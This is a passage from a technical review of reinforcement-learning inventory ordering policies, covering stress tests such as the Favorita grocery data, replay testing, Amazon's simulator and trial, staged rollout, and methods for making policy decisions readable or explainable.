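The penalty had almost no effect on performance. Across lead times of two to seven periods, the average reward changed by between −0.26% and +0.07% compared with training without a penalty. The largest loss came with the longest lead time and the heaviest penalty. Maggiar and colleagues attribute such losses partly to slower learning, since they stopped every training run after the same number of passes through the data. The small effect suggests that a policy can be made more predictable with little loss of reward. It also confirms that average reward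 is a poor guide to predictability, because policies that behaved quite differently in rare states scored about the same. The evidence for the improved behaviour is limited to plots for selected products, in which the orders follow the expected pattern more closely, and there is no count of the remaining violations.

### The Favorita grocery test

Stable simulated demand rarely pushes a policy into unusual states, so it can't show whether the penalty helps there. Maggiar and colleagues therefore ran a harder test using real weekly sales from Corporación Favorita, a grocery retailer in Ecuador, with generated prices and costs. They trained each policy on 26 weeks from 2013 that did not include Christmas, and gave it no calendar data to indicate that Christmas was coming. They then ran each policy on 30,000 products for 162 weeks, starting in January 2014, with orders taking five weeks to arrive.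 This period included several Christmases and the April 2016 earthquake, all of which caused sudden jumps in demand.

They repeated this with training sets of 100 to 10,000 products, drawing 200 sets of each size. On each set, they trained one policy with the penalty and one without. The typical policy did well with or without the penalty. With 100 products, the penalty improved the median reward by 0.69%, from 2,119 to 2,134. With 1,000 products the improvement was 0.06%, and with 10,000 it disappeared.

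Without the penalty, the average was about −4.4 billion with 100 products and −735,000 with 1,000, although more than half of the policies in each group did fine. A single policy that lost about 147 million per period would be enough to produce the average for 1,000 products. With 10,000 products the average was 2,232, close to the median of 2,240, so extreme losses had largely disappeared.

In one failure, for example, a policy without the penalty placed large orders after the earthquake emptied the shelves. When the orders arrived, stock rose well above the usual range in training, which was roughly 0 to 300 units for one of the products. Above that range, the policy kept ordering despite the stock it already had. This pushed stock even further outside the range, and purchases and stock kept growing. The version with the penalty, trained on the same products, recovered. Within the usual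 range, the two versions ordered almost the same quantities, so a planner who compared them in an ordinary month would have had no warning.

The paper also reports averages for the policies with the penalty, but they exactly match the medians of the policies without it, so they are probably a copying error. The main evidence that the penalty prevented disasters is the distribution of results for 1,000 products, where far fewer of the policies with the penalty did badly. This evidence is reasonable, but it comes from one retailer and one very large shock. The test was also unusually harsh, since a real grocer would include at least one Christmas in its training data. In a separate experiment on the same sales with instant delivery, the researchers trained the policy on a full year and told it how many weeks remained until Christmas. It then earned slightly more than a conventional system that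 forecasts first and orders afterwards, including in the weeks around the earthquake. Predictable events should therefore be included in the policy's inputs, while the penalty is more useful for limiting losses from unpredictable ones, especially for companies with few products to learn from.

### Why the penalty leaves gaps

The program applies the penalty only at states the policy visits during training. If stock never goes above 300 units in the simulator, the program does not penalize a policy whose orders rise with stock at 500 units. A network that learns the right slope up to 300 may keep it above 300. The Favorita results suggest that this often happens, but nothing guarantees it.

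Starting each simulation with a random amount of stock, as Maggiar and colleagues already do, can reduce the gaps. For a policy that could also return goods to the supplier, they started with up to 20 times the average demand, because otherwise the simulations would rarely have included an overstocked warehouse. Other researchers have applied penalties at points drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. This covers more of the range, but a long lead time creates so many combinations of stock that any sample leaves out most of them.

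### Networks that can't break the rule

The structure of a monotonic network guarantees that more stock never leads to a larger order, even in states that training never reached. Nolte and colleagues give a fairly simple design. They restrict the weights of an ordinary network so that its slope with respect to every input stays between −c and c. They then add c times each input that should only raise the output, so the slope for those inputs lies between 0 and 2c.

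An ordering policy needs the opposite direction, which only requires a change of sign. If c is one half, the order's slope with respect to stock always lies between −1 and 0, the range mathematicians have proved for the best order. Replacing negative orders with zero doesn't break the guarantee. If the Favorita test had used this network, the order for an overstocked product could not have risen as its stock grew.

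Maggiar and colleagues considered monotonic networks but decided against them, arguing that they are either too limited or hard to train, and that they enforce the direction of the response but not its size. The monotonic designs they cite date from 1997 and 2010. Nolte and colleagues' version does limit the size, and they report competitive accuracy on a range of problems. A particle physics experiment at CERN has used it since 2022 to decide in real time which collisions to keep. However, Nolte and colleagues didn't test it on inventory, and it doesn't ensure that recent orders have a greater effect than older ones. The limit on slopes also has to account for how the inputs are scaled. Alibaba rescales each product's stock before it reaches the network, so a slope of one half there wouldn't mean half a unit of goods per unit of stock.

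The built-in property can also be wrong for the business. A network with limited slopes can't reproduce the sudden jump of an (s,S) rule, so it would be a poor choice for a company with high fixed delivery charges. The company could instead train an ordinary network and then check mathematically whether it has the property, but Nolte and colleagues note that this can require an impractical amount of computation.

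The remapping with a cap on the target is probably the easiest protection to add to existing software, and it can be combined with the penalty. A monotonic network looks like the stronger option if it performs as well on inventory problems as on others, but that still needs testing.

### When demand changes its pattern

All of these methods concern how a policy responds to stock. Distribution shift can also change what the other inputs mean, so a policy's orders can get worse even while they remain perfectly predictable. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) gives an example using conventional methods rather than RL. The study fitted six ordering policies to past demand, then held them fixed while demand changed. One policy assumed that each period's demand was unrelated to the last. It was the most expensive of the six, at 908.6 per period, when recent demand did help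 to predict the next period's demand, and the cheapest, at 848.9, when the researchers removed that connection. The study concludes that managers should ask whether recent demand is still a reliable signal, as well as whether demand has changed. The same applies to a learned policy that relies on, say, social media trends.

Some learned policies are harder to predict because they have a memory. Haines and Baisa trained two kinds of policy to handle average daily demand that switched without notice between 5 and 25 units. One used the current stock, the orders on the way and the last five days of demand. The other used the same information plus an internal memory carried over from day to day. With instant delivery, the two earned about the same, but with a ten-day lead time, the policy with memory earned 329 and the other earned 151.

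That is a large gain, but memory makes the policy harder for planners to predict. Given the same stock and recent sales on two mornings, the policy could place different orders because its memory differed. To check how it responds to one more unit, a planner would also have to hold the memory fixed, and few would have a way to do that. The source of the gain is also unclear. Haines and Baisa attribute it largely to recognising which demand pattern was in force, but with averages as far apart as 5 and 25, a single day's demand would identify the pattern more than 99% of the time. The size of the gain is uncertain too, because they trained each policy only once per lead time and several were still changing when training ended.

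Retraining has the same effect more slowly, because a new network can use different coefficients even if its average results are similar. A planner who has learned that a typical promotion adds about eight units to an order might find that the next version adds twelve. Alibaba's turnover stayed stable through retraining, but planners can't infer from that whether the response to a promotion stayed the same.

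## How can a policy be tested before it places real orders?

Before a new or retrained policy places real orders, a company can test it by replay, also called backtesting. As in training, a program runs the policy on past demand, such as last year's, and adds up the costs its orders would have incurred.

Replay assumes that demand doesn't depend on the policy's orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chains*, a set of slides by Madeka, Foster and Kakade on Amazon's work, compares this to choosing a route for one car. The car barely affects traffic, so old traffic data can show how long a different route would have taken. Stock levels do depend on the orders, but the program can recalculate them with simple arithmetic.

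The four days from the first section can serve as a small replay test. The original rule had a target of 32 units. The table shows how a target of 38 would have performed on the same demand, again with a cost of 1 for each unit left over and 9 for each lost sale.

| Day | Demand | On hand (target 32) | Cost | On hand (target 38) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 18 | 13 | 45 | 13 | 45 |
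| Wednesday | 14 | 10 | 36 | 16 | 2 |
| Thursday | 8 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | | | 85 | | 53 |

The higher target raises Monday's order from 10 to 16, and the six extra units prevent Wednesday's shortage. Nothing can help on Tuesday, because an order placed on Monday arrives too late.

### Demand that nobody recorded

The table uses true demand, but a company's records would show only 13 sales on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, when stock ran out. If the program treats those sales as demand, the target of 32 costs 4 and the target of 38 costs 16, so the worse rule appears cheaper. The old rule looks almost perfect because the record contains only the demand it met. A policy trained on this record would learn to repeat the shortages.

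*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) estimates missed sales from page views on Amazon's website. It multiplies the number of views a product received while out of stock by its usual rate of purchases per view, then adds the result to recorded sales. If 50 people opened the page after Tuesday's stock ran out, and one view in ten normally leads to a sale, the estimate is 5 missed sales. Adding these to the 13 recorded sales gives a total demand of 18.

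Estimating missed sales from page views assumes that people who view a sold-out product are as likely to want it as other visitors. The estimate would be too high if the same disappointed customers kept checking back, and too low if some gave up before opening the page. The method can't be used for physical shops, which have no page views. One way to check any such method is to take days when the product never sold out, hide the afternoon sales and see how well the method estimates them.

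### How much a replay can prove

Replay can score any number of policies on the same record. Suppose the record covers N products over T periods, the reward per period lies within a range R, and there are K candidate policies. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the average reward per product is at most

T · R · √( log(2K/δ) / 2N )

for all the candidates at once. The number of candidates appears only inside the logarithm. With δ at 5%, testing a million policies instead of ten increases the bound by only about 70%. In a general RL problem, where actions can affect everything that happens next, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to the number of policies.

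With 80,000 products and a million candidates, the bound is about 1% of T · R. A few products earn most of a large retailer's revenue, so R is far larger than the average product's reward, and the bound could easily exceed the difference between two policies. The proof also assumes that products are independent of each other, but events such as Christmas affect all of them at once, and a two-year record covers only two Christmases however many products it includes. If the company has to estimate missing demand, the bound gains another term for the error in those estimates, which adding products won't reduce either.

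### Amazon's simulator and trial

Amazon's 2022 simulator replayed weekly demand, prices and purchase costs for 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019. It assumed that the policy could not affect prices, because Amazon matches its competitors' prices. The historical data has no lead times for weeks without an order, so the simulator drew lead times from a forecast. It also assumed that suppliers always delivered in full and placed no limits on the size or timing of orders.

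Madeka and colleagues trained the policies on the first 104 weeks and tested them on the last 19, which were not used in training. The table gives each method's reward as a percentage of what a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. The newsvendor rule is the base-stock rule with a target computed from a demand forecast. The refined rule adjusts that target for each product's average lead time.

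| Method | Starting with no stock | Starting with actual stock | Starting with the newsvendor rule's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule | 29% | 62% | 65% |
| Refined rule | 47% | 71% | 74% |
| Random-search RL | 56% | 76% | 78% |
| Amazon's chosen RL method | 58% | 74% | 79% |

In the last column, Amazon's method earned 21% more than the newsvendor rule (the paper's text gives 23%, which doesn't match its own figures). It earned only 7% more than the refined rule. The test ran from spring to August, so it didn't include a Christmas season.

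Madeka and colleagues warn that differences between the simulator and reality could eliminate an apparent improvement. For example, if real suppliers often deliver less than the full order, a policy that always buys too much might do better in practice than in the simulator, because its extra stock would cover the shortfalls. They recommend constantly recalibrating the simulator against real results.

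Amazon then ran a real 26-week trial with 10,000 products, randomly assigning each to the RL policy or to its existing system, which used the newsvendor rule. The policy reduced inventory by 12%, plus or minus 6, with no statistically significant change in revenue. Random assignment makes this better evidence than Alibaba's pilot on hand-picked products.

The revenue result is weaker than the inventory result. The paper gives no margin of error for revenue. Because a few products bring in most of the money, a trial of this size could miss a loss that matters to the company. The slides describe real-world results as "really hard to measure" for this reason. The trial also compared the policy with the newsvendor rule, not the refined rule, which had closed about two-thirds of the gap in simulation. It reported inventory and revenue instead of the simulator's reward, so it confirms the direction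 of the simulated improvement but not its size.

### Unreliable suppliers and full warehouses

*Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach) addresses some of the gaps in the 2022 simulator. Its version adjusts orders for minimum quantities and batch sizes, and allows suppliers to deliver only part of an order, in several shipments. For example, if a policy orders 100 units and the supplier has only 80, 40 might arrive this week, 24 next week and 16 the week after. The record doesn't include what a supplier would have sent for an order that nobody placed, so the simulator uses a forecast of arrivals for each possible order. This makes the simulator more realistic, but also more dependent on a model.

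The policies could buy from a fast supplier and a slower one that offered a discount. Over a 52-week test on the same Amazon data, the RL policy earned 21.5% more than a base-stock rule that used only the fast supplier. A simple rule for two suppliers earned 17.7% more than that base-stock rule, so most of the gain came from having the second supplier. An RL policy of the 2022 type, limited to the fast supplier, beat the base-stock rule by only 4.8%. The simulator, the rule and the test period all differed from those of 2022, so 21.5% is not a reliable general estimate of what RL adds.

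A replay that treats products separately also doesn't show when they compete for the same shelves. Liu and colleagues train a second network to forecast a price for storage space, which rises when space is scarce and leads the policy to order less. In tests on 100 simulated sets of storage limits, adding the price cut the average excess over the limit from 28.9% to 3.5% and reduced the reward by 0.3%. Stock was still more than 10% over the limit in 9.1% of weeks. The researchers note that many of the simulated limits were tighter than a real company would tolerate, and they report no real-world trial.

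### When customers and suppliers react

According to the slides, the world is "not perfectly exogenous", meaning that some of what the replay holds fixed depends on the policy's orders. Customers who keep finding empty shelves may stop coming. A supplier whose orders suddenly halve may give priority to other buyers. These effects can go unnoticed while a policy controls a few products and become important when it controls all of them.

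The assumption is weakest for companies that supply other companies. If a wholesaler fails to deliver, the shops it supplies may order extra to make up for the shortage, so the wholesaler's future demand depends on its own stock. The beer game, a classroom exercise, shows how severe this problem can become. A retailer, a warehouse, a distributor and a manufacturer form a chain, and each player orders from the next one up. Orders and deliveries take time, unmet orders wait, and players see only their own stock and orders. Their goal is to minimise the cost of the whole chain, but people tend to overreact to shortages, which sets off the bullwhip effect.

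In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) trained an RL policy to play one position in the game. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the long-run cost of each possible order, so the policy can choose the cheapest. After each training game, the program adjusted the reward to reflect the other three players' costs. Without this adjustment, a player who pays for storage but not for shortages would learn to order nothing.

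The other three players followed the base-stock rule, ordered at random, or used a formula from 1989 that imitates how people play. The table shows how the chain's total cost changed when the RL policy replaced a base-stock player. A negative number means the cost fell. Each number is an average over the four positions.

| The other three players | Demand between 0 and 8 | Demand around 10 | Demand rising from 4 to 8 |
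|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock rule | +12.6% | +5.8% | +41.5% |
| Human-like formula | −24.2% | −21.0% | −59.6% |
| Random orders | +6.3% | −23.4% | −7.0% |

The 41.5% is misleading because costs in that game were close to zero under both methods. The other results fairly clearly show that RL helps a lot when partners overreact, but can only do worse than the base-stock rule when partners are sensible, because the rule is then close to the best possible. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues conclude that their policy does well however the others play, but it did worse than the base-stock rule with random partners in one of the three games.

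The comparison also favours RL somewhat. The base-stock player kept the same target whoever it played with, and a target revised for erratic partners might have narrowed the gap. The RL policy seems to have trained with the same kind of partner it later faced. The results therefore show that a policy can learn to cope with bad partners, but not that a policy trained with good partners would cope if they turned bad. A company can test this by training the policy with one kind of partner and testing it with another. If the policy fails, retraining may be practical, since starting from an already trained network cut computing time in the simplest game from about 329 processor-days to 19.

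### Checking every possible future

Replaying historical data tests a policy on only one sequence of events, while simulation can test it on as many random sequences as the company has time to run. Formal verification calculates the probability of an event across all the futures that a model allows. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to an RL policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many is a problem, as is ordering too few. The model uses demand figures from a regional blood bank in the Netherlands and treats every four pools of platelets as one unit to keep the problem small.

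The method needs a policy that always gives the same order in the same situation and a model that gives the probability of each level of demand. Suppose the bank has 10 units on Monday, none of them about to expire, and the policy orders 7 for the next morning. The model gives a 15.7% chance that hospitals need 6 units, which leaves 4, or 11 after the delivery, and a 14.5% chance that they need 5, which leads to 12. Repeating this for every level of demand, and then for every situation that can follow, produces a Markov chain, a complete list of states with the probability of moving from each one to the next.

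A query then specifies an event and a time limit, such as running out of stock within 200 steps. Write pₙ(s) for the probability of reaching an empty state within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already empty. Otherwise,

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · pₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and p₀(s) is 0. The computer starts with n = 1 and works up to 200. The answer is exact for the model, apart from rounding. A thousand simulated runs of an event with a 2.9% probability would typically give anything from about 1.9% to 3.9%.

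Gross found a 2.9% probability that stock would be empty at least once within 200 steps, and a 1.1% probability that it would be full at least once. The model takes two steps a day, so 200 steps is about 100 days. Full stock is only a stand-in for wastage, since platelets can expire in a half-empty store. The stockout figure also appears to miss many shortages. The model adds the next delivery in the same step that it subtracts demand, so stock counts as empty only if nothing is arriving. In the example, if hospitals needed 12 units on Monday, they would be two short, but the query wouldn't count this as a stockout because Tuesday would begin with 7 units. A supervisor who wants to limit unmet demand should have the query count it directly.

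Another query helps decide when to alert a planner. In about half of the stockouts (1.5 of the 2.9 percentage points), stock had never fallen below 5 units before it hit zero, so an alert at 5 units would have given no warning. The alert might also fail in some of the other stockouts, because stock could have dipped below 5 units weeks earlier.

The trained policy was also far from the best possible. The problem was small enough for the computer to check every policy, and the lowest achievable stockout probability was about 3 in 10 billion. A supervisor who saw only the trained policy's 2.9% might have thought it was good.

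The number of states limits what the method can handle. There are 324,632 ways to divide up to 30 units among five ages. Counting single pools instead of groups of four, with the same capacity, would raise that to about 235 million. Gross includes only states that the policy can reach, which cuts the model from 1.68 million states to about 5,200. That makes larger problems feasible, but verifying a policy like Alibaba's, with 190 input figures per product, would require a probability model for how all those figures change. Verification is therefore most suitable for small, critical problems. Its results also depend on how accurate the demand model is. Gross suggests repeating the calculation for different demand levels, such as those in a pandemic, but doesn't report doing so.

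### A disruption test

In *From Heuristics to Reinforcement Learning*, Badakhshan, Badakhshan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of stress test in a simulation. Their supply chain had a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a retailer, and shortages drove some customers away, so demand depended partly on the policy. In the disrupted version, average demand rose or fell by 10% to 25% for two to four weeks, up to three times a year. The controllers saw only the previous week's demand and had no warning of the disruptions.

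The table compares an RL policy with fixed stock targets and with adaptive targets that respond to recent demand and customer losses. The loss combines unmet demand, lost customers, backlog and cash tied up in the business. The ranges cover two ways of tuning each rule.

| Controller | Loss, stable demand | Loss, disrupted demand | Unmet demand, stable | Unmet demand, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
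| Fixed targets | 10.3–10.5 | 29.2–29.6 | 16–18 | 106–115 |
| Adaptive targets | 9.5–10.1 | 25.1–26.8 | 12–15 | 124–134 |
| RL policy | 9.6 | 19.3 | 5 | 25 |

With stable demand, the best adaptive rule did slightly better than RL. Under disruption, the RL policy's loss doubled, while the simple rules' losses grew by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. The adaptive rules left more demand unmet than the fixed ones, probably because last week's demand was a poor guide during a shock.

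It isn't clear whether Badakhshan and colleagues retrained the controllers for the disrupted version. The fixed-target rules held about 15% more stock there, which suggests they did. If so, the test shows how well RL handles shocks it was trained on, which is easier than handling unfamiliar ones. The shocks were also fairly mild, and no supplier failed. A company should add harder cases from outside the training range, such as demand that doubles, a supplier that stops delivering or a promotions calendar that fails to load. It should look at the worst results as well as the average, because in the Favorita test in the previous section, some policies did well in ordinary months and then lost enormous amounts after one earthquake.

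### From silent running to full rollout

A policy that passes these tests can still fail on live data, so it makes sense to release it in stages. During silent running, the policy receives live data and calculates orders, but the old system still places the real ones. This can reveal missing data, wrong units and strange orders before the policy controls any stock. It can't show whether the policy's orders would have worked, because stock levels still depend on the old system's orders. The published results from Amazon and Alibaba come from later stages, so the case for silent running rests mostly on reasoning.

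For the same reason, planners shouldn't add up the orders a rule proposes while running silently. If the rule with a target of 38 ran silently beside the rule with a target of 32, it would propose 16 units on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, a total of 31. If its orders were actually placed, it would order 16 and then 9, a total of 25, because Monday's extra units would already be on their way.

A supervisor should keep the silent stage running until it has included a promotion and every large difference from the old system's orders has been explained. The company should also run the old system through the simulator and compare the simulated stockouts and stock levels with the real ones. If the simulator can't reproduce them, there is little reason to believe its forecast for a new system.

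Random assignment is the most important requirement for the pilot, and Amazon's trial used it. Before the pilot starts, the supervisor should also set its measures, length and stopping conditions. It should last several lead times, since the first orders take that long to show their effects. The number of products needed depends on the smallest loss the company wants to detect. Amazon's margin of error for inventory was 6 percentage points with 10,000 products, and halving it would take roughly 40,000. Close substitutes should go in the same group, because otherwise a stockout in one group would raise sales in the other.

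A pilot is too small to show how suppliers and warehouses respond when the policy controls everything, so the company should expand the policy's control in steps, checking at each step whether suppliers still deliver in full and on time and whether storage is filling up. It should keep the old system ready to take over and leave a small random share of products on a simple ordering rule for comparison. Limits on what the policy can order are also worth setting before the first real order.

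A company that retrained its policy as often as Alibaba does would go through about four versions during a 26-week trial, so a full trial is realistic only for a major change, such as a new reward or a new kind of network. For routine retraining, the company can automatically run the replay, the stress tests and a comparison with the previous version's orders, then have a planner look at the products whose orders changed most.

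## How can a policy's decisions be explained, and do explanations help?

When a retrained policy orders 60 units of a product and the previous version would have ordered 40, the planner who reviews the change needs to know why. A company can train a policy that people can read directly, as they read the base-stock rule, or it can train an ordinary neural network and use a separate program to explain the orders afterwards. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023) call a readable policy interpretable and use "explainability" for explanations produced afterwards. Other researchers use the words differently.

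A policy simple enough to read is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe what the policy does. But keeping the policy that simple might make its orders worse. An explanation computed afterwards doesn't limit how complex the policy can be, but it can be wrong.

### One curve for each input

A neural additive model is readable because it calculates the order as a sum with one term for each input:

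order = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each x is an input such as stock on hand, β is a constant, and each f is a small neural network that receives only that one input. After training, the company can plot each f as a curve, and the curves together describe the policy exactly. With invented numbers, Monday's order of 10 from the first section might come from this calculation:

| Input | Value | Contribution to the order |
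|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 12 |
| Stock on hand | 12 | −1 |
| Stock in transit | 10 | −3 |
| Forecast for three days | 30 | +2 |
| Order | | 10 |

Suppose the curve for stock on hand falls from −1 at 12 units to −3 at 16. Four more units on the shelf would then reduce the order by 2 whatever the other inputs were, so an order of 10 would become 8. Planners can't make this prediction for Alibaba's policy, because its coefficients can change whenever stock changes. A planner also only has to look at the slope of each stock curve to check that each extra unit in stock lowers the order by between 0 and 1 unit. This check covers every combination of stock levels in the plotted range, including those that never came up in training.

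The base-stock rule is additive, except that orders can't be negative, and each input has a linear effect on the order. A neural additive model can also represent nonlinear effects.

However, an additive policy can't let one input change the effect of another, which matters in a lost-sales problem. If the shelf holds 30 units on Monday, a unit on Tuesday's truck will almost certainly still be there on Wednesday, so Monday's order can be nearly one unit smaller. If the shelf is empty, that unit will probably sell on Tuesday, and the order should fall by much less. An additive policy has to make the same reduction in both cases.

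### An additive policy in a three-stage supply chain

Siems and colleagues tested additive policies in a simulated supply chain with three stages. The first stage sells to customers, each stage orders from the one above it, and the last orders from an unlimited source. Customer demand averages 20 units per period. Orders that can't be met immediately are filled later at a lower price. The policy uses 33 inputs (the current stock at each stage and all orders from the last ten periods) to set three orders, one for each stage.

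The researchers trained 20 additive policies and 20 ordinary networks with the same RL method, and ran each one 50 times for 60 periods. They averaged the results after leaving out the best and worst quarters. In some tests, demand jumped halfway through the run and gradually returned to normal.

| Test | Additive policy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 793 | 730 |
| Demand doubles at first | 727 | 630 |
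| Demand triples at first | 490 | 388 |
| Demand rises fivefold at first | −27 | −126 |
| Normal demand, after training with disruptions | 321 | 606 |

In this chain, making the policy readable didn't reduce performance in the standard test. The last row shows that practice with disruptions made both kinds of policy worse. Siems and colleagues call this surprising, but the results come from only five policies of each kind. They didn't test a base-stock rule, so we can't tell from them whether a much simpler readable rule would have done as well.

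A more serious problem is that the additive policies stopped being profitable when the researchers extended the runs to as many as 420 periods, while the ordinary networks continued to make money. The researchers suspect this happened because the additive policies leave out interactions between inputs, but they describe this explanation as speculative. Real warehouses operate for longer than 60 periods, so this result is a strong reason not to use such a policy without more testing. Averaging only the middle half of the results would also hide rare disasters like those in the Favorita test.

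The curves did show some sensible behaviour. At the stage nearest the customers, the order depended mostly on that stage's own stock and its supplier's stock. At the stage that buys from the unlimited source, current stock hardly mattered and recent orders mattered most, probably because those orders indicate how much is still on the way.

One of the curves would worry a planner because, at the stage nearest the customers, a large order in the previous period led to a larger order in this one. More stock on the way should normally mean a smaller order. A large order seven periods earlier did have the opposite effect, which limits overstocking. Siems and colleagues suggest that a large order in the previous period may be a sign of unmet demand, which the policy doesn't receive as an input. This is plausible but still a guess. The curve shows exactly how the policy uses the previous order,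 but not whether that use is sensible or the beginning of a bullwhip effect.

There are also many curves to read. Even this small supply chain needs 99, one for each pairing of its 33 inputs and three orders. The policy tended to run down its stock and then replenish it, but even its designers found it hard to tell whether this pattern came from stock thresholds, a schedule or something else.

### Decision trees found by evolution

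A decision tree is a series of conditions that ends in an action, for example "if the job needs more than four units of component A, outsource it; otherwise, make it". RL usually improves a policy through many small changes to its numbers, which doesn't work well for a tree's structure because a condition is either in the tree or not.

Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, combine RL with an evolutionary search. A program generates random decision trees. For each tree, an RL method, Q-learning, tries different actions in a simulator to find which works best at the end of each branch. The program then keeps the trees that earn the most, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process.

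The outsourcing rule above is the best tree the search found for a problem in which a fictional company has 100 customer orders, each needing up to 20 units of each of three components. An order earns 100 if it is on time and 50 if it is late. Outsourcing an order guarantees that it is on time but costs 30. The rule is simple enough to check by hand. If every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely, about 76 orders will need more than four units of component A, and the rule will outsource them. If all 100 orders arrive on time, the company earns 100 × 100 − 76 × 30 = 7,720 after outsourcing costs, close to the method's average of 7,666.

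A manager who read this rule might well object that the company would be outsourcing three-quarters of its work, especially since the paper describes the reward as encouraging internal production. The rule outsources so much because an outsourced order earns a reward of 70 and a late one earns 50, so outsourcing any order that would otherwise be late increases the reward. A neural network could have learned the same behaviour, but a manager would have had more trouble seeing it.

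On three versions of this problem, the trees earned about as much as a neural network trained by RL, with no statistically significant difference. The best methods that optimise the whole list of orders at once earned 1% to 3% more than the trees, but they have to start again whenever the list changes.

The other problem came from an Italian manufacturer of laser-cutting machines, where the policy sets the priority of each customer order. One author works for Adige, part of the BLM Group, and Adige is presumably the manufacturer. The table shows the total time needed to complete all orders, so lower is better. The first four sets of orders are artificial, and the last contains 345 real orders from 2021 to 2024.

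| Set of orders | Evolved tree | RL network | Earliest due date first | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both machine families | 455 | 452 | 462 | 453 |
| First family only | 439 | 437 | 445 | 437 |
| Second family only | 461 | 457 | 461 | 458 |
| Both families, spread over a year | 489 | 479 | 482 | 519 |
| Real orders | 1,737 | 1,873 | 1,510 | 2,055 |

The trees were slightly worse than the RL network on all four artificial sets. But random search, which tries thousands of sequences and keeps the best, also beat the trees on three of them, so these sets are too easy to test any method well. On the real orders, the tree's schedule was 7% shorter than the network's, but the due-date rule's schedule was 13% shorter than the tree's.

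Genetti and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that readable policies have to perform worse. That is reasonable when trees are compared with RL networks, but on the only real data, a rule that needs no learning performed best. The tree's first condition on those orders was the delivery date, so reading it would at least have pointed a planner towards the simpler rule. The researchers suggest that other methods might catch up given more computing time. They didn't compare the trees with the schedules that the company's planners use, or test whether planners understood the trees.

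A rule can also be readable without making sense to the reader. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses language models, not RL, to write and improve ordering rules. One of its rules, for a soft drink, bases orders only on stock on hand, ignores stock in transit by design, and caps the size of each order. Most planners would probably take this for a mistake, because the rule can order again for a shortage that an incoming delivery is about to cover. Yet its costs were 27.7% below those of the best classical rule for that product. It is one of a few selected examples, so the figure isn't typical and may be partly luck. A planner couldn't tell from the rule alone whether to trust it.

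### Feature attribution for one order

Most RL policies in use are not readable in this way, so their owners have to explain their decisions afterwards. A common approach is feature attribution, which divides an order quantity among the inputs that contributed to it. The best-known version is SHAP, which uses a game-theory formula for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

SHAP starts from the policy's average order over a set of comparison cases and measures how the expected order changes as each input becomes known. Suppose a policy has two inputs, current stock and whether a promotion is coming, and it orders 20 units on a Monday when stock is low and a promotion is coming.

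| Known inputs | Expected order |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Stock only | 12 |
| Promotion only | 15 |
| Both | 20 |

The number of units each input adds depends on which is considered first. The promotion adds 5 units if it is considered first and 8 if it is considered after stock, so SHAP credits it with the average, 6.5. Stock adds 2 units if considered first and 5 if considered second, so its credit is 3.5. The two credits add up to the 10 units by which this order exceeds the average order.

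If the marketing department cancelled the promotion last week, a planner could see from the attribution that the policy is relying on an out-of-date calendar. But the numbers apply only to this order. If stock were at its usual level, the same promotion would add about 5 units instead of 6.5. In an additive policy, the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others.

The numbers also depend on the comparison cases. If all of them came from days with promotions, the average order would be 15. The promotion would then get no credit and low stock would get 5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they are measured against different averages, and a planner who doesn't know which comparison cases the program used could easily misread them.

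A policy with 190 inputs has too many sequences to calculate them all, so programs approximate the result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) points out that these programs usually assume the inputs are independent. They may therefore test the policy on unrealistic combinations, such as a big promotion with an unusually low sales forecast, and its outputs for those combinations can distort the attribution.

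### Why an attribution can miss the reason

The long-run value of an action is often written as

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)].

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It consists of the immediate reward r and the expected value V of the next state s′.

An order placed on Monday arrives on Wednesday, so only its effect on future states can justify ordering 20 units instead of 12. SHAP divides the order quantity among Monday's inputs and leaves those states out. It shows that a promotion increased the order, but not what would have gone wrong with a smaller one.

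A more useful explanation would compare the order with an alternative. The company could start its simulator from Monday's state, try both orders many times and report the average results for Wednesday. With the earlier costs of 9 for a lost sale and 1 for a leftover unit, the comparison might look like this:

| Monday's order | Lost sales on Wednesday | Left over on Wednesday | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
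| 12 | 6 | 1 | 55 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

A planner can challenge this table. Six lost sales might seem too many for a small promotion, or the planner might know that the extra units won't fit in the warehouse. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator, but it gives the actual grounds for the decision.

Some training methods could supply part of this directly. For example, Alibaba could compare the long-run costs that its training method estimates for two orders, but these estimates would not separate lost sales from leftover stock. To do that, designers have to keep the parts of the reward separate throughout training, which is called reward decomposition. According to a review that Fischer and colleagues cite, this works only with certain methods related to Q-learning.

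### Explanations as hypotheses

Fischer and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of attribution by treating an explanation as a hypothesis that the evidence could contradict. They tried this on an RL policy for a large German manufacturer of household appliances. The policy decides which part a station makes next. The station makes eight types of part in lots of 50, which are kept in a store of limited size until four assembly lines use them on fixed schedules.

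Its reward gives priority to keeping the assembly lines supplied. A secondary aim is to avoid switching between parts, which requires setup work. The reward measures the danger of an idle line as

criticality = (demand in the next 24 hours that the store can't cover) / (time the stored parts will last).

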